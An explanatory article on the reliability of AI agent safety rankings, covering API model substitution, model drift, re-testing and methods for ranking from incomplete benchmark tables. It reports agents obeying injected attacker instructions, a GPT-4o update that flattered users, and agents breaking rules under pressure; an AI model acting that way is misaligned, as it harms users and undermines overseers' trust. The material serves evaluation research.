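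Resellers can also switch models. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, James asked the cloud company Vercel why his benchmark results for Gemini 3 Pro looked wrong. Vercel replied that it had sent the requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro to keep customers' apps working, "even if it's not the exact model".

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems because an evaluator can save the files with a checksum, a short code that changes if the files change, and run the same weights years later. This works only for tests on the evaluator's own hardware. A company that hosts the same model can still change the precision, add a system prompt or make a mistake, and most people have to rely on such a company for the largest models.

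### What early studies of drift found

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task, including sensitive questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. GPT-4's accuracy fell partly because the model became less likely to reason step by step when asked.

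Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed many people's reading of the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. They objected that the first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, so a model that switched its usual guess from "prime" to "composite" would appear to lose nearly all its ability. They also noted that the newer GPT-4 scored lower on coding because it put formatting characters around its code, and the scoring program tried to run those characters too. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test, which produced the figures above.

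Both sides agreed that the behavior had changed. A safety ranking could have a similar scoring problem. If an update changes how an agent formats its tool calls, a scorer may no longer detect unsafe actions, and the reported unsafe rate will fall even though the agent is no safer.

Chen and colleagues compared results from only two dates. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT the same questions from 21 benchmarks, some every month and some every day, which makes it easier to see when a change happened.

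Some changes last only a few days. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI started to reverse the update three days later and said that its pre-release tests had not tracked this behavior. If an evaluator had tested ChatGPT that weekend, the results would have been accurate, but OpenAI would have mostly withdrawn that version before anyone read them.

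### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

Since 2024, researchers have built statistical tests that compare an API's answers with those of the model it is supposed to serve. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed one that works with nothing but the text of the answers. For an open-weight model it goes like this:

1. The auditor chooses 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues took 100-character passages at random from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue them.
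2. The auditor runs the published weights and collects ten continuations of each prompt, up to 50 tokens long, then collects ten more of each from the API. That makes 250 answers from each source.
3. A program takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character.
4. It averages these counts for pairs from the published weights, for pairs from the API, and for mixed pairs. The distance between the two sources is the first average plus the second, minus twice the average for mixed pairs.
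5. The auditor mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 1% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose that, on average, two answers from the published weights match in 14 positions, two from the API match in 15, and one answer from each match in 13. The distance is 14 + 15 − 2 × 13 = 3. If the API served the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

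In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected lower precision or a hidden watermark 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints (each being one model served by one host) for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. They compared each endpoint with the weights at two common levels of precision, so a host could not fail just for using the lower one. No audit cost more than a dollar. The paper discloses that one of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

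A flagged endpoint may still be serving the same model, and its answers may be just as safe. On a coding test, the distance between endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. A ranker who finds a mismatch therefore can't use the distance to correct the old unsafe rate, and has to rerun the safety test on that host.

Closed models are harder to check because the auditor has no weights to compare with. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared official APIs with "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that don't document where their answers come from. They found 17 such services in 187 research papers, so some published results may come from a different model than the one named.

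Researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers. Their main method was to send each endpoint a fixed set of questions and match the answers against a library of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched the wrong model, and another three matched the right one poorly. At two resellers, requests for GPT-5 got answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model.

Safety scores measured through the resellers were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than those measured through the official APIs. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller. These were chat tests, but an agent benchmark run through the same services would have the same problem.

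All three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints had matched the right model in the identity check, but they scored about 37% on medical questions, compared with 84% for the official version. Their lower harmfulness may therefore partly reflect less useful answers, though Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Passing an identity check isn't enough to show that a host will reproduce a safety score.

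Identity checks also make mistakes. On six endpoints that the researchers set up, the matching method wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the endpoint served the right model and missed 5% of substitutions. The test by Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. If five of 100 endpoints served the wrong model, the matching method would catch nearly all five but also wrongly flag about three others. A ranker should therefore confirm an alarm before accusing a host.

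A dishonest host can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats this as the difficult case because most answers remain genuine. The effect on an average is limited, though. If the real agent has an unsafe rate of 20%, the substitute has 40%, and the host sends a random 10% of requests to the substitute, the measured rate is 22%. The risk is greater if the host can recognize a benchmark and send its requests to the genuine model.

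One way to reduce that risk is to make the check look like normal use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that needs only one request per prompt and works with ordinary questions. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services return, because, according to the paper, checks based only on answers are often not robust against realistic substitution.

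### How often hosted models change

Cheaper tests made continuous monitoring practical. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the probability of each likely token, and a lasting shift in those probabilities suggests something has changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

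The researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. Few closed models return the probabilities needed for monitoring, so this doesn't mean that open-weight models change more often. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many hosts, returned these probabilities.

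The rate varied by host. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year and Chutes, the host with the most endpoints, had 0.8, while at least three of the ten hosts had none. If changes came at random at those rates, an endpoint would have a 67% chance of changing at least once within six months at Fireworks and a 33% chance at Chutes. The method can detect a single step of extra training, so many of these changes may not have noticeably affected safety. Even so, age is a reason to doubt a result from a host like Fireworks or Chutes.

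For APIs that don't return probabilities, the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues uses prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. A tiny change to the model can alter which token is more likely. They found suitable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tried. The method works best at the lowest temperature, which will make it hard to use with APIs that no longer accept that setting.

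Neither method can replace a safety test. A separate filter that blocks only harmful requests won't affect the answer to the letter "x", so a provider could strengthen or remove the filter without triggering an alarm.

### Re-running a fixed set of tasks

A ranker should record the date, the host, the settings, the system prompt, and the versions of the model, scaffold, benchmark and judge. The evaluator should also save every transcript, including the agent's tool calls, because a later reader may need to check whether a change in results came from the agent or from the scoring.

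The next step is to repeat a fixed set of tasks on a schedule, such as every three months, and whenever a provider announces a change or a lightweight monitor raises an alarm. Including one open-weight model that the evaluator runs from saved files helps because its weights can't change. If its unsafe rate moves by more than chance would explain, the cause is probably the scaffold, the test environment or the judge.

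Providers also retire the models used as judges. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to grade harmfulness, and OpenAI will shut it down on January 14, 2027. Before a judge is retired, an evaluator can have it and its replacement grade the same saved transcripts. Suppose the old judge calls 12% of them unsafe and the new judge calls 17% unsafe. If the new judge then calls 20% of the transcripts from a new run unsafe, about 3 points of the 8-point increase come from the agent and 5 from the change of judge.

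Most agent benchmarks are too small to detect moderate changes. Suppose an agent's true unsafe rate rises from 10% to 20%. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real change of this size four times out of five, with false alarms 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The number of tasks needed on each date is about

7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.10² = 196.

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false alarm rate, the part in parentheses measures how much chance affects the two results, and the final 0.10 is the size of the change. The table uses a slightly more exact formula, which gives 199.

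| True change in unsafe rate | Tasks needed on each date | Chance of detecting it with 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 686 | 11% |
| 10% to 20% | 199 | 29% |
| 10% to 30% | 62 | 71% |
| 20% to 30% | 294 | 21% |

A 50-task benchmark would detect a rise from 10% to 20% about three times out of ten, and AgentHarm's 110 basic tasks would detect it a little more than half the time. A re-run that finds "no significant change" on a benchmark of this size is therefore weak evidence that the old score still holds. The ranker should publish the range of changes that the data can't rule out.

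Using the same tasks on both dates helps because the evaluator can compare each task's two results. If 10% of tasks go from safe to unsafe and none improves, about 76 tasks are enough to detect the change. If 15% get worse and 5% get better, the evaluator needs about 155. Fifty tasks are still too few. If unsafe cases rise from five to ten and no case improves, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold.

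Frequent testing can flag changes that never happened. An evaluator who makes 12 independent checks a year, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm for a model that never changed. Repeating the test before changing the ranking will remove most false alarms. Repeats cost money, so it makes sense to start with the models that are closest in the ranking.

A ranker should mark a result as outdated as soon as the provider withdraws the tested version or reroutes requests for it. Results for aliases and for products with hidden system prompts need an expiry date, perhaps three months after the test, because the provider may change the model or prompt without announcing it. A result for saved open weights run on the evaluator's own hardware doesn't need an expiry date, though it is weak evidence of how the same model performs on another host.

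### How mixed dates change the order

Rankings often compare a model tested last week with one tested a year ago. The older result makes a model look less safe than it is if the developer has since added a filter or fixed the model without renaming it. It makes the model look safer than it is if an update made the model less safe, or if attackers have since found methods that the old test didn't include.

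Newer models may also have an advantage from seeing the test cases in training. AgentHarm and AgentDojo both date from 2024, so nearly every current model could have been trained on their test cases. Comparing a model's rates on the old cases with its rates on new cases of the same kind would show how much this helped.

These errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose lower scores are safer, and Maple scored 24% in January. Its developer then added a filter that cut its score to 14%. Oak scored 18% in October, but it had been trained on the test cases, and it scores 26% on new ones. The ranking still puts Oak 6 points ahead, although Maple's true score is now 12 points lower than Oak's.

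Once a provider retires a model, nobody can retest it, so any error due to chance stays in its published score. If a developer published the best result from ten equally safe variants, it might report 11% when the true rate was 20%. A later test would probably give a higher rate, but only if the model were still available. Scores that are too high by chance also stay, but developers have no reason to choose those for publication. On balance, the scores that nobody can recheck are therefore likely to make withdrawn models look too safe.

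The four models whose AgentHarm scores appear at the start show how quickly this happens. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025. Google Cloud's *Model versions* gives May 24, 2025 as the retirement date for the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-4o ends in January 2027. Only Mistral Large 2, which had the worst score, has weights that anyone can download. Within about two years of AgentHarm's publication, it will be the only one of the four whose record can still get worse, because outsiders will no longer be able to test the others with a harder attack or a better judge.

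## Calculating an order from an incomplete table

After testing, the ranker has to calculate an order from a table that still has empty cells. Every way of doing this involves a guess about the missing results, even if nobody writes the guess down. The guess can only be good if a model's known results help predict its missing ones, and on agent safety tests they seem to help very little.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

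Li and colleagues tested 12 models on four of the benchmarks described earlier. They gave each model 50 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, 50 injection cases from each of AgentDojo's five simulated workspaces, and 50 cases from InjecAgent. They used a strengthened form of the InjecAgent attacks because the ordinary form almost never worked on most models. The ODCV-Bench rates cover 78 to 80 runs per model.

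The table gives unsafe rates in percent. The last two columns are not part of the study.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | Average | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 | 22.5 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 55 | 0 | 33 | 23.5 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 | 24.8 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 | 29.5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 | 32.0 | 5= |
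| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 76 | 0 | 36 | 32.0 | 5= |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 97 | 0 | 25 | 33.5 | 7 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12 | 89 | 0 | 35 | 34.0 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 | 36.8 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 | 37.8 | 10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 | 45.8 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | empty | 92 | 42 | 16 | – | – |

The safety ranking depends on the benchmark. Grok 4.20 has the worst rate on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best rate on ODCV-Bench and shares the worst on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% rates to capable agents following every instruction they read, including the attacker's.

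Li and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every benchmark gives the same order. Four unrelated orders would average a W of 0.25. For the 11 models with complete results, they report a W of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, meaning that unrelated orders would agree at least this well 94% of the time. Recalculating W from the published rates, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19 and a p-value of about 0.67. The difference may come from how ties were handled, since ten of the 11 models tie at zero on InjecAgent. Both values are below 0.25, so neither shows more agreement than expected by chance.

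Chance errors in the tests can't explain all of this disagreement. The models ranked in similar orders on four of AgentDojo's workspaces, with pairwise rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.76 to 0.92. The correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench was −0.53, so models that resisted injection tended to break more rules under pressure, although this correlation was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A missing result for a whole benchmark is much harder to estimate than one for a single workspace, which could probably be estimated from the other three.

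Only five models completed AgentDojo's fifth workspace, so some AgentDojo cells seem to average four workspaces and others five. The table doesn't show this difference.

### What one missing cell does

Li and colleagues decline to combine the four benchmarks into a single leaderboard, and the averages above are only an illustration. A 12% rate of breaking rules and a 100% rate of obeying attackers measure different dangers, but an average treats a point of each as equal. It also gives prompt injection half the weight, because two of the four tests measure it. Weighting the three dangers equally would move Claude from 4th to 3rd, even with no results missing. The averages are also noisy. The first three models are only about 2 points apart, and each average has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

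We can still use the table to see how a missing result changes the order, by deleting one and recalculating. Without its AgentDojo result, Claude averages 6% and moves from 4th to 1st. Without its AgentHarm result, Grok averages 36.3% and moves from 11th to 9th.

The next table shows where several simple methods would place these two models and Llama 4 Maverick, whose AgentHarm result really is missing.

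| Method | Claude without AgentDojo (true place 4th of 11) | Grok without AgentHarm (true place 11th of 11) | Llama 4 Maverick (true place unknown, of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average whatever results exist | 1st | 9th | 12th |
| Drop that benchmark for every model | 1st | 4th | 12th |
| Fill the gap with the other models' average | 2nd | 5th | 11th |
| Adjust that average for the model's other results | 1st | 4th | 11th |
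| Combine partial rankings | 1st | 10th | 8th |

None of the methods restores Claude or Grok to its correct position, because each model's deleted result was its worst and every method replaces that result with a better one.

### Averaging whatever results exist

The available-case average adds up a model's results and divides by the number of results it has. As with Birch in the invented table, this amounts to filling each gap with the model's average on its other tests. The error is easy to calculate when one result is missing:

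full average − available-case average = (missing result − average of the others) ÷ number of benchmarks

For Claude, that is (100 − 6) ÷ 4, or 23.5 points. With ten benchmarks, the same 94-point difference would shift the average by 9.4 points. Adding benchmarks therefore reduces the effect of one missing result, but several missing results can still shift the average substantially.

The method ignores how hard each test is, so skipping a hard test helps a model and skipping an easy one hurts it. Llama 4 Maverick is hurt by having no AgentHarm result. The other 11 models average only 15% on that test, so most of them have a low rate that brings down their overall average. This is an exception to the rule that a blank on a safety table helps the model. Llama comes last by this method, but any AgentHarm rate below 33% would have put it ahead of Grok.

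### Comparing only complete results

A complete-case comparison avoids guessing missing results by dropping either every model that lacks a result or every benchmark that lacks one.

Dropping models gives a fair order for the ones that remain, apart from chance errors in the results. But it has the same drawback as the coverage filters described earlier. Dropping Llama removes the only model on which InjecAgent attacks often worked, so a reader might conclude that such attacks no longer matter.

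Dropping a benchmark keeps all the models in the ranking but changes what it measures. Without AgentHarm, Grok rises to 4th of 11. That is its correct place on the other three tests, but the ranking no longer covers harmful requests, where Grok was by far the worst. Anyone who drops a benchmark should state which danger the ranking leaves out.

Both habits are common in research on language models. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) describes them as the two main ways researchers deal with missing scores, and warns that they can give biased and unreliable results.

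### Filling a gap with the column average

Another simple approach is to replace a missing result with the average of the other models' results on the same benchmark. Unlike the available-case average, this accounts for the benchmark's difficulty, but it assumes that the untested model is typical.

For Claude, the method works slightly better than the available-case average. The other ten complete models average 75% on AgentDojo, so Claude gets 75% in place of its real 100% and comes 2nd. The method works much worse for Grok. The other models average 10% on AgentHarm, so Grok gets 10% in place of its real 74% and moves from last place to 5th.

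A developer could take advantage of this rule by withholding its model's result on any test where the model does worse than average. This would improve the model's position, and the worst model would gain the most.

Filled cells can also distort the results of a more advanced method that treats them as real scores. Lin and Lin compared ways of summarizing capability scores that developers had reported. They estimated each model's overall ability from some of the benchmarks and checked how well the estimates predicted the models' order on the rest. Filling the gaps with averages and then extracting the main pattern gave a rank correlation of 0.65. A similar method that used only the real scores reached 0.78, and even a plain average of standardized scores reached 0.77.

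### Combining partial rankings

Himmi and colleagues use each benchmark's ranking of the models and ignore the scores. A benchmark that has results for only some of the models gives a partial ranking, and they consider every full ranking consistent with it.

Suppose a test ranks an agent called Aspen ahead of another called Beech, and nobody has tested a third, Spruce. There are three possible full orders:

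- Spruce, Aspen, Beech
- Aspen, Spruce, Beech
- Aspen, Beech, Spruce

The method gives each order the same weight. Aspen beats Beech in all three orders and Spruce in two, and Spruce beats Beech in two. The method calculates these shares for every pair of models on every benchmark, adds them up, and ranks the models by the totals, which is known as a Borda count. Listing every possible order would take far too long for even a dozen models with many gaps, so Himmi and colleagues derived formulas that give the shares directly.

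Using places instead of scores solves the problem of unlike scales, but not the problem of missing results. On average, an untested model lands in the middle of the order on that test, however it did on the others. This is much like filling the gap with the column average, and a developer can exploit it in the same way, by withholding a bad result.

Using only the order also discards the size of the differences. Attacks on InjecAgent succeeded 42% of the time against Llama 4 Maverick and 2% of the time against Grok. For a safety ranking, that difference may be the most important fact in the column, but Llama finishes just one place below Grok on that test. This is the main reason Llama comes 8th of 12 by this method and 11th or 12th by the others.

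### Fitting a curve for each benchmark

Some methods borrowed from educational testing treat benchmarks like exams of different difficulty. They assume that each model has one hidden ability and that each benchmark has a curve giving the expected score at each level of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a general capability score from the research organization Epoch AI, uses this approach. It uses whichever scores exist to estimate each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination (how steeply its curve rises).

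Lin and Lin use this curve in their own method, Balance of Benchmarks:

expected score = Φ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with ability. Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value. For a safety test, the score could be the share of cases in which the agent behaved safely. If θ is 0 and a is 1, the expected score is 84% on a test with a difficulty of −1 and 16% on a test with a difficulty of 1.

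The computer starts with rough estimates of the models' abilities, fits the curves to them, and then adjusts each estimate to bring the model's expected scores as close as possible to its real ones. Lin and Lin repeat this six times. The fit uses only the filled cells, so a model that took only hard tests can be compared fairly with one that took only easy tests, as long as other models' results link the two sets of tests.

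The method makes the strong assumption that every curve rises with ability, so a model expected to do better on one test is expected to do better on all of them. Claude behaved safely in 94% of AgentHarm cases and Grok in 26%, but on AgentDojo Claude scored 0% and Grok 60%. No pair of abilities can produce both results. The method would still return an ability for each model, and the ranker would have to check the errors of the fit to notice the problem.

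Balance of Benchmarks also gives less weight to scores far from their curve. This makes sense when an outlier comes from a typing error or an unusual setting. But on a safety test, an outlier could reflect a real danger that the ranking is supposed to show, like Grok's 74% on AgentHarm.

Another feature of the method deals with tests that overlap. It compares the written descriptions of the benchmarks and gives less weight to those that resemble each other:

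weight = 1 ÷ (1 + total similarity to the other benchmarks)

If AgentDojo and InjecAgent had a similarity of 0.8 and resembled no other tests, each would get a weight of 0.56, so together they would count as 1.1 tests instead of two. When Lin and Lin added four copies of a benchmark to their table of 354 model configurations, models moved by an average of 1.9 places with equal weights and 0.6 places with weights based on similarity.

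Missing results can also distort the weights. If a model had an AgentDojo result but no InjecAgent result, injection would count as only 0.56 of a test, about half its weight for a fully tested model. Lin and Lin therefore calculate separate weights for each model from the benchmarks reported for it, which cut the movement in rank to 0.3 places. However, benchmarks with similar descriptions can still give different results. Claude scored 100% on one of these two prompt injection benchmarks and 0% on the other.

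### How real gaps affect the order

When Lin and Lin gave the nearly full BIG-bench table the same gaps as developers' reports, the rank correlation with left-out scores fell from 0.23 to 0.08. The table covers 30 older language models and 143 tasks, and 0.08 is the average over 24 samples of reports.

Neither equal weights nor weights based on descriptions prevented the loss. Lin and Lin also shuffled which tasks were missing while keeping the number of results per model the same. The correlation then fell to 0.11, so most of the loss came from having few results, and a smaller part seems to have come from which results were missing.

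Even the full table gave a weak correlation. On developers' own reported scores, the same method gave a correlation of about 0.80. The BIG-bench figures are probably the better guide to agent safety tables, because agreement between safety benchmarks is also very low.

In another experiment, Lin and Lin made the chance of keeping a result depend on its score. At the strongest setting, a score one standard deviation above its task's average had about seven times the weight of an average score in the draw. Each cell below gives the correlation with left-out scores, followed by the average number of places models moved from their position in the full table.

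| Share of results kept | Chosen at random | Mostly high scores | Mostly low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17, 3.7 places | 0.11, 5.0 places | 0.07, 6.6 places |
| 50% | 0.21, 2.2 places | 0.13, 3.9 places | 0.13, 5.1 places |
| 75% | 0.21, 1.3 places | 0.15, 3.4 places | 0.19, 2.9 places |

A table with 75% of its results, chosen mostly because they were good, was about as unreliable as a table with 25% chosen at random. Readers therefore can't judge how far to trust an order from coverage alone. The figures are rough, since each comes from only three draws on 30 models, but at every level of coverage, models moved more places when results were chosen selectively than when they were chosen at random.

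### Predicting the missing scores

Low-rank completion looks for a few patterns that run through the whole table and uses them to predict the empty cells. BenchPress, the version developed by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, works in four steps:

1. It stretches percentage scores near 0 and 100, using log(s ÷ (100 − s)). On the new scale, the step from 90% to 99% is as large as the step from 45% to 90%.
2. It puts every benchmark on a common scale, with the same average and spread.
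3. It fits a formula to the known scores.
4. It uses the formula to predict the missing scores and converts them back to percentages.

The formula is:

predicted score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets show how far the model and the benchmark are from the overall average. The model also has two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and the benchmark has v₁ and v₂. Their products account for models that are unusually good at certain kinds of test. The computer sets these numbers to bring the predictions close to the known scores, with a small penalty for large values.

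Two numbers per model are enough to summarize capability scores because scores on most of the benchmarks are correlated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two patterns explained over 90% of the differences between models in blocks of their table with no gaps. The first pattern was general capability, and the second separated fields such as coding and competition mathematics.

When known scores were hidden, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for the column average. It correctly ordered 92.1% of pairs of models whose true scores on the benchmark were at least five points apart, and 83.8% when closer pairs were included. In some of these pairs, only one score was predicted and the other was real.

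The median error was 4.6 points, so half of the errors were larger. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculated ranges designed to contain the true score 90% of the time, which were about 27 points wide. With a range that wide, an agent with a predicted unsafe rate of 15% could be one of the safest in a panel or one of the more dangerous.

Scores for new models are harder to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for 27 models, using only data from older models and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score and 4.8 with five. Those figures count the known scores as predictions with zero error, so the errors on the scores BenchPress actually predicted were larger.

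### Whether these methods carry over to safety

BenchPress works because a model that does well on one capability test usually does well on others. In the table by Li and colleagues, this is not true of the safety tests. A simple check is to hide each of the 44 results for the 11 models with no missing results, one at a time, and predict it from the others. Guessing the other ten models' average on the same test gives a median error of about 6 points. Adjusting that guess for how the model did on its other three tests raises the median error to 13 points.

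Using a model's other results to estimate a missing score roughly halves the error on capability benchmarks but doubles it on these safety benchmarks. The exact numbers don't mean much, because the panel is small and the adjustment uses only the two offsets from the BenchPress formula, on unstretched rates. But a more advanced method would still need a pattern shared across the benchmarks, and these four show little sign of one.

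The method is least accurate on the results that matter most. It predicts a rate of 8% for Grok on AgentHarm, but the real rate is 74%. Putting the benchmarks on a common scale first, as BenchPress does, still gives a prediction below 20%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos provide little direct evidence about safety. Their one safety benchmark is a group of tests from an evaluation toolkit called OLMES. For each benchmark, they looked for the other benchmark that best predicts it. The typical correlation between a benchmark and its best predictor was 0.97. The safety tests had the lowest, at 0.62, and their best predictor was a coding test called HumanEval. The safety tests were also among the five benchmarks with the weakest link to general capability.

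Predicting the safety score from HumanEval alone gave a median error of 5.8 points. This method differs from the one behind BenchPress's overall figure of 4.6, so 5.8 isn't BenchPress's error on the safety tests. A small error in points also doesn't guarantee a correct order. If most models score between 80% and 90%, guessing 85% for every model is off by at most 5 points for those models but doesn't show which is safer.

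Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that prediction errors were larger when a benchmark's scores varied widely between models, when few models had results, and when no closely related benchmark was available. AgentDojo's rates vary widely in the table by Li and colleagues, from 40% to 100%. Agent safety benchmarks often have results for only a few models and no closely related benchmark.

Safety tables also contain many results of exactly 0% or 100%, including 13 of the 47 in that table. The formula in BenchPress's first step gives infinity for these values, so the program has to move them slightly inwards. How far it moves them affects the result, because on the stretched scale 0.1% is about as far from 1% as 1% is from 9%.

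Predictions are even less accurate when the table covers few models. Helm and colleagues tested low-rank completion on 18 language tasks. With 93 models and half of the results available, the average error was 0.105, on scores that mostly run from 0 to 1. With ten models it was 0.139, and it rose to 0.208 when only 20% of the results were available. Many agent safety comparisons cover about ten models and are missing many results.

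Their own method also compares the text of the models' answers, and it reduced the error in the sparsest case to 0.171. A similar method might help with agents, whose transcripts contain much more information than a single unsafe rate. For example, the unsafe rate doesn't distinguish an agent that noticed an attack but failed to stop it from one that never noticed.

Asking a language model to guess the missing score has a different risk, because the guess may depend on the reputation of the model being scored. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 a model's known scores and those of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the models' and benchmarks' names and 4.7 without them. They point out that the names let it use models' reputations and perhaps scores it had memorized. In a safety ranking, a developer with a good reputation would tend to get good predicted scores, even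 for a model that had become less safe.

Predictions are more useful for deciding which tests to run. BenchPress estimates the reliability of each prediction, and the fifth it rated most reliable had a median error of only 1.8 points. An evaluator with a limited budget could start by testing the cells with the least reliable predictions. The same approach could work for safety tables, but the reliability estimates would first need to be checked on safety results. Predicted rates belong in a separate column until a test confirms them, because readers who find them among the measured results will assume that somebody ran the agent.

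## Testing how far the gaps could change the order

Even if a ranker can't predict a missing unsafe rate, it must lie between 0% and 100%. Calculating the model's score with each of those values gives its bounds, the lowest and highest scores it could have. If the model ranks in the same place with both scores, the missing result doesn't affect its place.

### The best and worst possible place

In the table of 12 models, Llama 4 Maverick has unsafe rates of 92%, 42% and 16% on three benchmarks and no AgentHarm result. If x is the missing rate, its average is

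(x + 92 + 42 + 16) ÷ 4 = 37.5 + x ÷ 4,

which lies between 37.5% and 62.5%. Nine models average 36.8% or less, so Llama comes after all nine whatever x is. It would beat Gemini 3.1 Pro only if it carried out none of AgentHarm's 50 tasks, and Grok 4.20 only if its rate was below 33%. Llama therefore ranks 10th to 12th, and the first nine places are settled without the missing test.

*What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) applies the same idea to comparisons between ranking systems and calls it Manski's worst-case bound, after the economist Charles Manski. Unlike the Heckman correction, the bound requires no assumption about why a result is missing.

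Bounds also work for the two results deleted earlier to test the averaging methods. Without its AgentDojo result, Claude Opus 4.6 could average from 4.5% to 29.5% and rank 1st to 4th. Without its AgentHarm result, Grok could rank 4th to 11th. They actually rank 4th and 11th, the worst place in each range, because the deleted result was each model's worst. If developers tend to withhold bad results, a cautious reader should look first at a model's worst possible place.

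Each missing result widens a model's bounds by 100 points divided by the number of benchmarks, which is 25 points here and would be 10 with ten benchmarks. If AgentDojo results were missing for all 11 models with otherwise complete results, the bounds would determine the order of only five of the 55 pairs, and Grok would be the less safe model in all five.

Assuming that a missing rate falls within the range of the other models' results narrows the bounds, but it can exclude the model's true place. For Llama, the assumption gives an AgentHarm rate between 4% and 74%, which places it 11th or 12th. If Grok's rate had been missing, the same assumption would have placed it between 4th and 7th, because no other model has an AgentHarm rate above 20%. Its true place is 11th. A ranker who narrows the bounds should therefore publish the full ones too.

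### Adding chance to the bounds

These bounds treat the measured results as exact, although each comes from a limited number of cases. The 33% at which Llama and Grok would tie depends on seven measured rates. If the cases are independent, chance errors in those rates give it a standard error of about 12 points. Its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 57%, so even a completed AgentHarm test might not show which of the two is safer.

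*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) proposes a procedure that checks for missing results first, then for differences that could be due to chance. It labels a comparison "unsupported" if one agent has no results on part of what the score is meant to cover. If both agents have results, the comparison is "underpowered" when the uncertainty range for their difference includes zero or the difference is smaller than 2 points. Other labels mark pairs whose order depends on who graded the runs or on how much weight each kind of task gets. A pair that passes every check is labeled "stable".

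Huang applied this to the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks. Of the 45 pairs, 39 were underpowered, one depended on the weights and five were stable. None was settled after a correction for making 45 comparisons at once. Most agent safety benchmarks have fewer cases than this, so even a safety table with no gaps would probably leave the order of many neighboring models uncertain.

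The "unsupported" label is stricter than the bounds. Under Huang's rule, nobody could compare Llama with any other model on all four benchmarks, while the bounds place Llama behind nine other models. The stricter rule makes sense when several results are missing, because the bounds are then too wide to determine much of the order.

Huang also calculates how much the weights would have to change for two entries to swap places. Each benchmark in the table of 12 models has a weight of 25%. Moving about 13 percentage points of weight from AgentHarm to AgentDojo would bring Grok, in 11th place, level with Claude, in 4th. The choice of weights can therefore matter as much as a missing result, even when both models have results on every test.

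### When a failed run looks safe

The scoring rule affects how safe an agent looks after a failed run, and the July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues gives enough detail to measure by how much.

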